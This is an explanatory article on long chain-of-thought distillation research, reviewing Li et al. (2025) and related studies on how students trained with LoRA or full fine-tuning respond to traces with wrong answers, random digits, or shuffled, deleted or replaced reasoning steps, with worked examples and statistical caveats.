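# Structure and content in long chain-of-thought distillation: the findings of Li et al. (2025)

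## What the Berkeley team trained and measured

A long chain of thought is a written reasoning process, usually thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), in which a language model tries approaches to a problem, checks its steps and backtracks before answering. OpenAI's o1 models brought the technique to wide attention in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with openly available weights that writes out such reasoning in full. DeepSeek built R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers over a very large number of attempts and takes a lot of computation. Distillation takes less computation and trains a student model on text that a stronger teacher model has already produced.

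In February 2025, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, working with the software company Anyscale, reported that a student needs surprisingly little of that text (Li, Cao et al., 2025, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*). The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters, on 17,000 examples of long reasoning, and its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 16.7 to 56.7 percent. The team also damaged the examples on purpose to find out which features the student depends on. *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, a revised version published that November, added details of the training runs and a statement of limitations.

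### A worked example

One competition problem from the paper gives an idea of what changes. For how many integers $n$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(n^2)-(\log n)^2}{\log n-3}}$$

a real number, with logarithms to base 10? Writing $x$ for $\log n$ turns the fraction into $x(2-x)/(x-3)$, which can change sign only at $x = 0$, $2$ and $3$, that is, at $n = 1$, $100$ and $1{,}000$. One test value per interval then settles the matter. The fraction is −1/2 at $n = 10$, about 2.26 at $n = 300$, and −8 at $n = 10{,}000$. It is zero at 1 and 100 and undefined at 1,000. The integers that qualify are therefore 1 and everything from 100 to 999, which makes 901.

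The base model (the student before distillation) found the intervals but then required $\log n$ to be a whole number and answered 1. A conventional short solution that Li and colleagues print for comparison also fails. It starts from the false premise that the denominator must be positive, derives two incompatible conditions, drops one and gives 100 as the answer.

The long trace (one written-out chain of thought) for the same problem reaches 901 much less directly. It lists the intervals without their endpoints, breaks off with "Wait", adds the endpoints, and tests each case. Then it reconsiders several times whether 100 belongs to an interval or stands alone, since counting it twice would give the wrong total. After distillation, the student wrote similar reasoning and answered 901. Li and colleagues count reasoning keywords in a model's output, words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively"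 that they treat as signs of checking or backtracking.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

The training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict each next token of given example texts. For a problem $x$ and a trace of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

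At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss falls as the token that comes next in the trace becomes more probable. The formula has no term for whether the answer is right. In the logarithm trace, "901" takes up a few tokens among thousands, and each of them counts as much as a token of "Wait". Correctness affects training only through the team's choice of which traces to train on.

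Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced at Microsoft, changes far fewer. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds a trained correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. A $5{,}000 \times 5{,}000$ matrix has 25 million entries. At rank 64, $A$ and $B$ together have 640,000, or 2.6 percent as many. Li and colleagues used rank 64 for some runs and 256 for others, and reported that LoRA updates under 5 percent of the parameters.

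### The recipe

The team chose hard problems because earlier work suggested that these help most. The math problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection of competition problems, and the programming tasks came from two other collections, APPS and TACO. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the difficulty of the math problems. The team kept textbook-style competition problems above level 3, olympiad problems above level 8, and all problems from past American competitions except those from the years it later used for testing.

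The traces came from two teacher models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba that was no larger than the student. For QwQ, Li and colleagues compared each mathematical answer with the known solution, ran each program, and discarded every trace that failed. That left 12,000 mathematics and 5,000 coding examples. The Berkeley group, which calls itself NovaSky, reported in its January 2025 blog post *Sky-T1* that GPT-4o-mini rewrote QwQ's traces into a regular format, because the checking software often could not find the final code in the raw text.

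The R1 traces came from a public dataset, Bespoke-Stratos-17k. According to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos*, the company followed the Berkeley pipeline but did not reformat R1's text, and it used GPT-4o-mini to filter out wrong mathematical solutions. Berkeley's matching rules had rejected many correct solutions, and the new filter raised the share of correct solutions retained from 25 to 73 percent. The R1 and QwQ training sets therefore differ in formatting and filtering as well as in teacher, so a gap between the students trained on them cannot be attributed to the teacher alone.

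Li and colleagues used an ordinary training setup, with batches of 96 examples and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and 0.0001 for LoRA. Full fine-tuning took 20 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. For the January model, NovaSky reported a 19-hour run that made three passes through the data and cost about $450. Three passes over 17,000 examples come to only about 530 weight updates.

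### The scores

Li and colleagues tested their models on five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench contain competition mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks. AIME was the hardest of the mathematics sets for the base model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The LoRA scores for R1 traces come from rounded labels on a bar chart.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | LiveCodeBench |
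|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 48.9 |
| 17,000 R1 traces, full fine-tuning | 90.8 | 56.7 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 57.0 |
| 17,000 R1 traces, LoRA | 91 | 50 | 83 | 56 | 55 |
| 7,000 QwQ traces, full fine-tuning | 87.8 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 57.3 | 57.5 |
| 7,000 QwQ traces, LoRA | 86.6 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 17,000 QwQ traces, full fine-tuning | 87.8 | 33.3 | 70.0 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
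| 17,000 QwQ traces, LoRA | 86.6 | 33.3 | 90.0 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| o1-preview | 85.5 | 44.6 | 87.5 | 59.2 | 59.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (teacher) | 90.4 | 33.3 | 75.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Full fine-tuning produced the headline AIME score of 56.7; LoRA reached about 50 with the same traces. Both scores are above the 44.6 of o1-preview, the OpenAI model the team chose for comparison, although later models have far surpassed o1-preview and every score in the table. The student scored below R1, for which Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos-32B* lists an AIME score of 79.8.

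Further training on mathematics does not produce these gains by itself. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on short worked solutions from NuminaMath, its scores fell from 84.8 to 70.4 on MATH-500 and from 16.7 to 13.3 on AIME. Training on about 4,600 long QwQ traces instead raised the scores to 89.2 and 40.0, and lengthened the model's answers to AIME problems from about 800 tokens to well over 10,000. The two runs changed scores in opposite directions on all four mathematics benchmarks, although the short solutions also came from a different source, so length was not the only difference between the runs.

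The gains also came early in the data. With training sets of 4,000 to 64,000 R1 traces, the average over the four mathematics benchmarks went from 54.2 for the base model to 69.4 at 16,000 traces, and it kept improving beyond that point. (In their comparison of damaged traces Li and colleagues print 56.7 as the base model's average, but the four scores beside it average 54.2.)

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

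With QwQ traces, the two methods perform similarly. Full fine-tuning leads by 1 or 2 points on some benchmarks, LoRA leads on AIME in one pair of runs, and 7,000 traces do about as well as 17,000. Earlier research had found LoRA weak on tasks that require learning new knowledge, so its success here suggested to Li and colleagues that long reasoning depends less on knowledge than on patterns of reasoning.

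*LoRA Without Regret*, a later study by Thinking Machines, offers a simpler explanation for the tie. It compared prediction loss under LoRA and full fine-tuning over a wide range of ranks and dataset sizes. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, for both general instruction-following and reasoning, and fell behind once the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. By this explanation, a tie is expected with a dataset of this size and reveals little about the kind of thing the student learned. Thinking Machines also found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning. The Berkeley team used that ratio, so the comparison was fair in at least that respect.

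Models trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning can also differ internally even when they score the same. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures.

### How precise the scores are

AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, so each problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. The AIME scores of 56.7 for full fine-tuning and 50 for LoRA differ by two problems.

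A standard error puts a rough size on the part that chance plays. If a model solves a share $p$ of $N$ problems, and those problems are a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At 40 percent on AIME this is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 30}$, or about 9 points. It is about 6.6 points for a typical AMC score and 2 or less on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which are much larger. Treating the four benchmarks as independent, the standard error of their average is

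$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{9^2 + 6.6^2 + 1.4^2 + 1.9^2} \approx 3 \text{ points},$$

and about 4 points for the difference between two such averages. Comparisons between models may be somewhat tighter than that, because the models answer the same problems and tend to fail on the same hard ones. By this yardstick the rise from 16.7 to 56.7 on AIME is secure: it amounts to 12 problems and about three and a half standard errors. Gaps of 2 or 3 points in an average are not.

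The formula leaves out variation in training. Li and colleagues trained each model once, so we can't tell how much a second run with the same data would have differed from the first. Some of their results give reason for caution. On AMC, full fine-tuning on 17,000 QwQ traces scored 70.0 and LoRA 90.0, a gap of eight problems out of 40. The same two models tied on AIME, and LoRA was slightly behind on the other three benchmarks, so a real advantage for LoRA on AMC alone is not very plausible. Similarly, in the data-size comparison, the headline model, trained on 17,000 R1 traces, averages 73.2 on the four mathematics benchmarks, nearly 4 points more than the model trained on 16,000.

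Testing conditions also affect scores. The group's January model card, NovaSky's *Sky-T1-32B-Preview* (2025), gives QwQ 50.0 on AIME, while the later paper gives it 33.3, a difference of five problems. QwQ is a fixed public model, so its training can't explain the difference. The base model's score on MATH-500 also rose from 76.2 in January to 84.8 in February, which is too much for chance on 500 problems and points to a change in prompts, settings or grading. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine smaller models 20 times each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points when they changed only the random seed, which governs the chance element in a model's output. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on benchmarks as small as AIME.

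Other groups' results have nevertheless supported the central finding. Bespoke Labs trained the same base model on the same R1 traces, with the same batch size and learning rate, and measured 63.3% on AIME, two problems above the Berkeley result. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested a smaller distilled model from Bespoke Labs over ten runs and found that it beat the model it was fine-tuned from, including on AIME 2025, which was held after the distilled model's release.

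Li and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. They did not compare their student models with models that learn long reasoning through reinforcement learning. Most of their conclusions also rest on small datasets of 7,000 or 17,000 traces, and may not hold at the scale of DeepSeek's own distillation, which used 800,000 examples.

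## How much corrupted content the student tolerates

Li and colleagues separated content from structure to find out which features of a long trace a student depends on. Content is the numbers and reasoning keywords within each step, along with the final answer. Structure is how the steps follow from and refer to one another.

For each content test, the team changed one feature of the content in its standard training set of 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ. It trained the base model on each version, including the original, with the same hyperparameters (settings such as batch size and learning rate) and averaged the scores on the four mathematics benchmarks. The correct-trace model, trained on the undamaged traces, averages 66.3, compared with 54.2 for the base model.

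### Wrong answers, random digits and missing keywords

For the wrong-answer test, the team trained the student on about 4,600 QwQ traces that all ended in a wrong answer. The student still averaged 63.1.

In the digit test, Li et al. replaced 20, 50, 70 or 100 percent of the digits in correct traces with random digits from 0 to 9, which can produce statements such as "1+1=3".

For the keyword test, the team listed twelve words and phrases from QwQ and R1 traces, including "Wait", "Hmm", "But" and "Let me verify". GPT-4o-mini found the sentences containing them, and the team randomly removed 20, 50 or 100 percent of these keywords.

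Li and colleagues describe the results as losses against the correct-trace model, for instance 3.2 points for wrong answers. That sounds small, but the whole benefit of training on correct traces is only about 12 points. Percentages of the final score can mislead in the same way. The wrong-answer model reaches 95 percent of the correct-trace model's score, but the base model reaches 82 percent of it with no training on traces at all. A more informative measure is the share of the gain that survives the damage:

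$$\text{share of gain retained} = \frac{\text{damaged-trace score} - \text{base score}}{\text{correct-trace score} - \text{base score}}.$$

For wrong answers, the share is about 73 percent (8.9 of 12.15 points). The table gives the share for every version, calculated from unrounded averages.

| Training traces | Average score | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, undamaged | 66.3 | 100% |
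| Wrong answers only | 63.1 | 73% |
| 20% of digits random | 64.5 | 85% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 83% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 64% |
| 100% of digits random | 2.7 | far below zero |
| 20% of keywords removed | 62.3 | 67% |
| 50% of keywords removed | 65.9 | 97% |
| 100% of keywords removed | 63.0 | 72% |

These shares are rough. The standard error of a difference between two averages is about 4 points, a third of the gain, so the true share for wrong answers could easily be 40 percent or 100 percent. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost. Removing a fifth of the keywords apparently did more harm than removing all of them. Leaving aside the version with every digit random, all seven damaged versions score below the correct-trace model, which suggests that the damage does some harm. But all seven are compared with the same correct-trace run, so a lucky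 score on that run would make every damaged version look worse.

Without the word "Wait", the logarithm trace described earlier would still go back and add the missing endpoints. The keyword result therefore mainly shows that a student doesn't need the usual labels for checking and backtracking. It is unclear whether the students trained without keywords still checked their work, because Li and colleagues report only benchmark scores for them.

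### Why the score collapses when every digit is random

The digit scores decline gently up to 70 percent and then collapse. Li and colleagues offer no explanation, but a simple calculation suggests one.

Suppose that a trace contains "7 + 5 = 12" and that the team replaces 70 percent of all digits. The final 2 stays as it is with probability 0.3. Otherwise a random digit takes its place, and one time in ten that digit is again a 2. The probability of finding a 2 there is therefore

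$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37,$$

while each of the nine wrong digits appears with probability 0.07. Over many such examples, the training loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match these frequencies. The right digit then remains the student's best guess by a factor of about five. With half the digits replaced, the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.05. With all of them replaced, every digit has probability 0.1, and nothing in the traces favours the right one.

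In this account, random errors do little harm because they follow no consistent pattern. If the team had changed every 2 to a 3, the student could have learned the error.

The figure of 0.37 assumes that the student can tell what the original digit was, perhaps because the same number recurs elsewhere in the trace. If the student can use only the visible sum, the signal is much weaker, since the 7 and the 5 may be random too. All three digits survive untouched with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$. Otherwise, the last digit fits the visible sum by chance, one time in ten. The fitting digit is therefore only slightly more likely than each of the others, with probability 0.124 compared with 0.097.

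The explanation also depends on how the student chose its tokens during the tests. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, a model always writes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose each digit is one token and a student has learned exactly the 0.37 probability of the right digit. At temperature 0, it writes the right digit every time. At temperature 1, it gets a three-digit answer right about 5 percent of the time ($0.37^3$), however good its reasoning. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of each right digit to about 0.76, so the student gets all three right about 43 percent of the time.

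Li and colleagues do not state the temperature for these tests. They report 0.5 only for a separate experiment, in which they drew 128 answers per problem. The student trained on 70 percent random digits solved 85.6 percent of MATH-500, which would hardly be possible if it got even a quarter of its digits wrong. So either the team tested at or near temperature 0, or the student did not fully learn the noise in its training data and kept much of the base model's arithmetic.

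In both cases, the good score at 70 percent is weak evidence that numbers are dispensable, because enough information about the right digits may have survived. The drop at 100 percent suggests that they matter. A student that ignored the digits in its traces would have stayed near the base model's 54.2, but training reduced this one's score to 2.7, and it scored zero on AIME.

The collapse does not appear in the November 2025 conference version. Li and colleagues plot all types of damage only up to about 70 percent there, and they omit the sentence that reported the collapse. They also drop the original subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!"

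### What a wrong trace contains

Traces with wrong answers contain a different sort of error from random digits. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, print a typical case. The problem asks for the product

$$\frac{8}{4} \cdot \frac{12}{8} \cdot \frac{16}{12} \cdots \frac{2008}{2004}.$$

Each factor has the form $(n+1)/n$, with $n$ running from 1 to 501, so the product is $\frac{2}{1} \cdot \frac{3}{2} \cdots \frac{502}{501}$. Every numerator except the last cancels against the next denominator, leaving 502. The wrong trace uses the same general form and cancellation, but its index runs from 2 to 502, which gives 503/2.

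This trace is wrong mainly in its last line. Nearly everything else is sound, including the decision to look for a pattern and the step of writing out the factors. Because the training loss counts every token equally, a student trained on this trace is taught almost the same thing as one trained on the correct trace.

The Berkeley team's matching rules rejected many correct solutions. If the wrong-answer set came from the rejected traces, it probably included right answers in an unexpected format.

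### A larger comparison of right and wrong traces

Yu and colleagues ran a similar test of training on wrong answers, with more data and several students. They took 3,000 mathematics problems from the DAPO-Math-17K collection and had Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, write 16 solutions to each. Grading software marked 22,222 of the solutions correct and 25,778 incorrect. They trained each student once on the correct set and once on the incorrect set, then tested each resulting model on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. The table shows the average scores under the ordinary training loss. The last column is calculated from the other three.

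| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

Yu and colleagues also trained every student with a second loss, which gives less weight to tokens that the student finds improbable. Across both losses, the students trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones and retained 94.7 percent of the gain, well above the 73 percent in the Berkeley test. Their larger experiment deserves more weight because scoring 16 answers per problem removes much of the luck. The students also answered at temperature 1, so their tolerance of wrong traces can't come from a test setting that always selects the most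 probable token.

The exception is Llama, the only student from outside Alibaba's Qwen family. On 2,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, it scored 59.8 when trained on correct traces and 54.6 when trained on incorrect ones, a gap too large to be explained by chance variation in its answers. Under the second loss, Llama's gap on MATH disappeared and it retained 95 percent of its average gain, so these results don't establish a difference between model families.

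Most of these traces are short for long chain-of-thought traces. Qwen3-4B wrote them with its extended reasoning mode off, and they average 1,337 tokens. In a smaller repeat with the mode on, the 4B student scored 46.5 with correct traces and 44.4 with incorrect ones, and the 1.7B student scored 20.9 and 20.4. Both students kept more than 90 percent of the gain when trained on incorrect traces. With a teacher from another family, Google's Gemma3-12B, the scores for correct and incorrect traces differed by less than a point.

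To see whether students memorize wrong answers, Yu and colleagues tested two students on the problems they had trained on. The 4B student solved 13.1 percent of them before training, 36.4 percent after training on correct traces and 34.6 percent after training on incorrect ones. The explanation for the random digits doesn't directly apply here, because the right digit was still the most common one when 70 percent of digits were replaced, whereas no trace in the incorrect set ends in the right answer. The student must have reached the right answers through the sound steps in the traces and what it could already do.

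However, the two sets differ in difficulty and size as well as correctness. Problems that the teacher solved in all 16 attempts appear only in the correct set, and problems that it never solved appear only in the incorrect set. The incorrect traces therefore tend to come from harder problems, which may make better training material and so hide some of the harm from the errors. The incorrect set is also 16 percent larger.

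Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to local errors. Their teacher was competent, and they acknowledge that many of its failed traces are "near-correct". They propose sorting errors by type, for example to compare arithmetic slips with invalid decompositions of a problem. Until someone does this, the result is weak evidence about traces in which the reasoning itself breaks down.

### Whether to filter out wrong traces

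If wrong traces are nearly as useful as right ones, discarding them wastes data. Yu and colleagues tested this with their smallest student. It averaged 20.4 on the five benchmarks when they trained it on 512 correct traces alone, and 26.4 when they added five incorrect traces for each correct one. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew, up to the largest set of 5,120.

Adding traces also lengthened the training. The team made 15 passes through every mixture, so at its usual batch size of 128, training took about 60 weight updates for the 512 traces and 360 for the full mixture. The experiment shows that adding wrong traces is better than adding none when correct ones are scarce, but the team did not compare this with adding the same number of correct traces.

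Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Hint Tuning*, while teaching reasoning models to write less on easy problems. They trained one student on all 1,000 of their traces and another on only the 421 with correct answers. The student trained on all the traces scored higher on two 2025 competitions, with 50.0 percent against 43.3 percent on AIME and 53.3 percent against 33.3 percent on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

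Filtering removed more than half of the data, so the two students differ in both the amount and the correctness of their training data. Size may not be the main reason for the gap. In a separate test with a different student, Fan and colleagues found that 500 traces did almost as well as 1,000 on AIME 2024 (50.0 against 52.5). They attribute the gap to reduced variety, because filtering had mostly removed long, exploratory attempts at hard problems, and the lengths of the remaining traces varied far less. A random 421 of the 1,000 traces would have made a fairer comparison.

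The student in this experiment was also a reasoning model before training, with scores of 73.3 on AIME and 40.0 on HMMT. Both training sets lowered its AIME score, while the unfiltered set raised its HMMT score and the filtered set lowered it. The comparison therefore tests how well a model keeps its reasoning ability while learning to be brief, which is a different task from learning to reason at length.

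## What happens when the order of reasoning is broken

In the other half of the Berkeley experiment, Li and colleagues damaged the traces' structure, in which they include reflection, self-checking and backtracking across many steps. They first used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to divide each of the 4,618 correct traces into steps wherever there was backtracking, self-checking or another break from linear reasoning. A step could be many sentences long, and the team moved steps without changing their wording.

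The team then deleted, shuffled or replaced 33, 67 or 100 percent of the steps, which gave nine training sets. The replacements, which Li and colleagues call "inserted" steps, were random steps from correct traces for other problems. Each trace has a thought section followed by a solution section, which gives the answer with an orderly explanation. The team altered only the thoughts, so every student still trained on intact solutions.

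An invented trace shows what each operation does. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, and the solution section gives 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Slashes separate the steps.

| Version | Thoughts |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5, so 53. / Wait, multiples of 15 are in both lists. There are 6, so 47. / Let me check the rule up to 15. It gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, and so does counting by hand. |
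| Middle step deleted | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5, so 53. / Let me check the rule up to 15. It gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, and so does counting by hand. |
| Middle step replaced | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5, so 53. / Alternatively, use the angle sum. The third angle is 70 degrees. / Let me check the rule up to 15. It gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, and so does counting by hand. |
| All steps shuffled | Let me check the rule up to 15. It gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, and so does counting by hand. / Wait, multiples of 15 are in both lists. There are 6, so 47. / There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 of 5, so 53. |

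After the deletion, the check subtracts 1, but no earlier step explains why. The replacement removes the same explanation and puts a step about a triangle in its place. The shuffled version has every sentence of the original, but it starts by checking a rule that hasn't been stated yet and ends on 53, just before a solution that gives 47.

### Scores, length and symptoms

The table shows the average score across the four mathematics benchmarks, the share of the gain retained, and the average length and number of reasoning keywords per answer to AIME problems. The shares are calculated from unrounded averages.

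| Training traces | Average score | Share of gain retained | Tokens on AIME | Keywords on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.2 | 0% | 825 | 0 |
| Correct, undamaged | 66.3 | 100% | 13,088 | 143 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 67% | 13,451 | 161 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 25% | 16,221 | 201 |
| 100% of steps shuffled | 56.1 | 16% | 18,054 | 210 |
| 33% of steps deleted | 62.3 | 67% | 11,889 | 143 |
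| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | −5% | 6,798 | 90 |
| 100% of steps deleted | 49.5 | −38% | 620 | 0 |
| 33% of steps replaced | 63.7 | 78% | 12,858 | 127 |
| 67% of steps replaced | 52.0 | −18% | 12,864 | 165 |
| 100% of steps replaced | 44.5 | −79% | 5,304 | 44 |

The six students with heavier damage score 9 to 22 points below the correct-trace model, more than chance can plausibly explain.

Deletion is the least informative of the three operations because it also shortens the traces. When every step is deleted, only the solution section remains, and the student writes about 600 tokens per AIME problem. This is effectively training on short worked solutions, which lowered the base model's scores in the NuminaMath comparison. The student trained with 67 percent of steps deleted still writes eight times as much as the base model and uses many keywords, but it scores no better. Li and colleagues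 acknowledge that the loss of length may have contributed.

Short output can't explain the fully shuffled model's low score, because answers grew longer and contained more keywords as shuffling increased. Average length on AIME rose from 13,088 tokens to 18,054. Elsewhere, the paper reports an average of 15,902 tokens on AIME for what appears to be the same correct-trace model, so the counts are not exact, but the fully shuffled model writes more by either figure. Very long output might explain a little of the low score if the tests had a length limit that cut off some answers before the solution.

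After training on shuffled traces, the student opened more than 92 percent of its answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. It also referred to earlier calculations and cases that had never appeared. The student seems to have learned the disorder in its training traces quite faithfully, since accurate imitation would produce roughly the same percentage. Llama cut the traces at points of backtracking and checking, so nearly every step except the first begins with such a word. In a fully shuffled trace of $k$ steps, the original first step stays first with probability $1/k$, and the trace opens with such a word the rest of the time. For a dozen steps, that is $1 - 1/12$, or about 92 percent.

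### How much damage is 67 percent?

Li and colleagues compare two drops in AIME score in their introduction to show that structure matters more than content. Randomizing half the digits lowered the score by 3.3 points, or one problem, while shuffling 67 percent of the steps lowered it by 13.3 points, or four problems. In the conference version, they plot every kind of damage on a single axis, labeled as the percentage of modification.

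However, a percentage of digits and a percentage of steps are different units. Damaging a third of the steps left averages of 62.3, 62.3 and 63.7, about the same as the 62.0 left after the team randomized 70 percent of the digits. Structure looks more important only when about 67 to 70 percent of the steps or digits are damaged. The ranking reverses at 100 percent, where randomizing all the digits lowered the score to 2.7, far below the result of any structural damage.

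Counting the links between neighboring steps gives a better idea of the dose. If the team damages a randomly chosen share $q$ of the steps, the passage from one step to the next survives only when both steps are untouched, which has probability

$$(1-q)^2.$$

The share of links between steps that stay intact is 0.44 when a third of the steps are damaged and 0.11 when two thirds are. Damaging 67 percent of the steps therefore breaks nearly nine links in ten. With 70 percent of digits randomized, by contrast, the right digit may still be the most common one at every position. The calculation ignores steps that depend on much earlier ones, and shuffled steps that happen to land beside their old neighbors. By this estimate, the student kept 67 to 78 percent of its gain even with more than half of the links broken.

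If the harm comes from broken links between steps, one large gap should do less harm than many small ones. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, using 1,000 long traces and the same student model as the Berkeley team. They treated each paragraph as a step and kept only the first 100 and last 100 steps, which removed about a fifth of all tokens. In a trace of 300 steps, this breaks a single link. For comparison, they also kept 200 steps chosen at random from the whole trace, which would break more than half of the links in the same example.

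The student averaged 73.5 on two mathematics benchmarks and a science benchmark after training on full traces, 75.2 on traces with the middle removed, and 70.9 on randomly chosen steps. For a smaller student with 8 billion parameters, the three scores were 63.9, 64.5 and 58.2. The small gains from removing the middle could be due to chance, but the cut clearly did no serious harm. This fits poorly with Li and colleagues' view that students need examples of dead ends and recoveries, because the middle of these traces contained slightly more backtracking than either end. Random gaps did less harm with more data. When Hwang and colleagues trained the smaller student on 100,000 traces from another collection, random selection lowered its score by 1.7 points instead of 5.7.

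Another of their comparisons suggests that structure involves more than logic. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the traces at about half their length, with instructions to keep the logical structure and every essential step. The larger student's average fell to 60.1, a much bigger drop than random deletion caused. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the rewriting disturbed both the wording patterns and the underlying structure. The shorter text may also have taught the student to write less.

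Training on reasoning with badly placed gaps can even be worse than training on no reasoning. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model trained on the teacher's full reasoning completed 41.5 percent of its website tasks, and one trained without reasoning completed 33.6 percent. When the researchers cut off each block of reasoning after 500 characters, often mid-thought, the success rate fell to 31.0 percent. With a 250-character limit, it fell to 26.8 percent.

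### Whether shuffled traces do harm

Li et al. (2025) give the base model's average as 56.7, but the correct figure is 54.2. The error makes the model trained on fully shuffled traces, which averages 56.1, look slightly worse than a model with no training on traces. It is actually 1.9 points ahead of the base model, and the model trained with 67 percent of steps shuffled is 3.1 points ahead. The correction also puts the model trained with 67 percent of steps deleted roughly level with the base model, instead of 3 points below it. The conference version still has 56.7 in the chart of damaged traces, while a different chart gives the base model 54.1.

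The fully shuffled model's lead is too small to count as a benefit. The model solves two more AIME problems and one more AMC problem and scores slightly higher on OlympiadBench, but it scores 3 points lower on MATH-500. The student learned very little from the shuffled traces that helped it solve problems, but training on them did not make it worse overall. Only full replacement, which left the student almost 10 points below the base model, gives fairly strong evidence that long but damaged traces can do lasting harm to a student's scores.

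### When the steps belong to another problem

A replaced step is well formed and correct, but it is about the wrong problem. Li and colleagues count replacement as damage to structure, but they define content as what is inside a step, and replacement changes all of it. Deletion also removes content. Of the three operations, only shuffling keeps the content and changes the order, and it did the least damage at the two higher levels of modification.

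Comparing the fully shuffled and fully replaced students shows roughly how much irrelevant steps add to the harm from disorder. Disorder alone lowered the average score from 66.3 to 56.1. Using steps from other problems lowered it to 44.5, a further loss of about the same size. Part of this further loss may come from length, because the replaced-step student wrote much less on AIME.

The response lengths are also a clue to what went wrong. The model trained on correct traces writes 3.7 times as many tokens on AIME as on the easier MATH-500, but the student trained on fully replaced steps writes between 5,100 and 5,400 tokens on all four benchmarks. In its training traces, the problem gave almost no information about the thoughts that followed, so the student could lower its loss by learning to write thoughts unrelated to the problem. Like the student whose thoughts the team had deleted, it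 then had to produce a solution without useful reasoning, and several thousand irrelevant tokens made this harder.

A separate, much smaller experiment points in the same direction. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialized in mathematics, on only ten short step-by-step solutions, repeated 20 times. They damaged the examples in different ways and tested each resulting student on five mathematics benchmarks, leaving out AIME and AMC because they were too small.

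| Ten training examples | Average score | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 0% |
| Correct | 64.0 | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 62.6 | 94% |
| Steps out of order | 52.4 | 56% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 | 53% |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 | 34% |
| Final answers only | 8.3 | far below zero |

Wrong answers in the training examples barely lowered the model's scores, as in the Berkeley experiment. Disordered reasoning lowered them a lot, and mismatched solutions lowered them even more. Yang and colleagues still stress the importance of logical order when they discuss these results.

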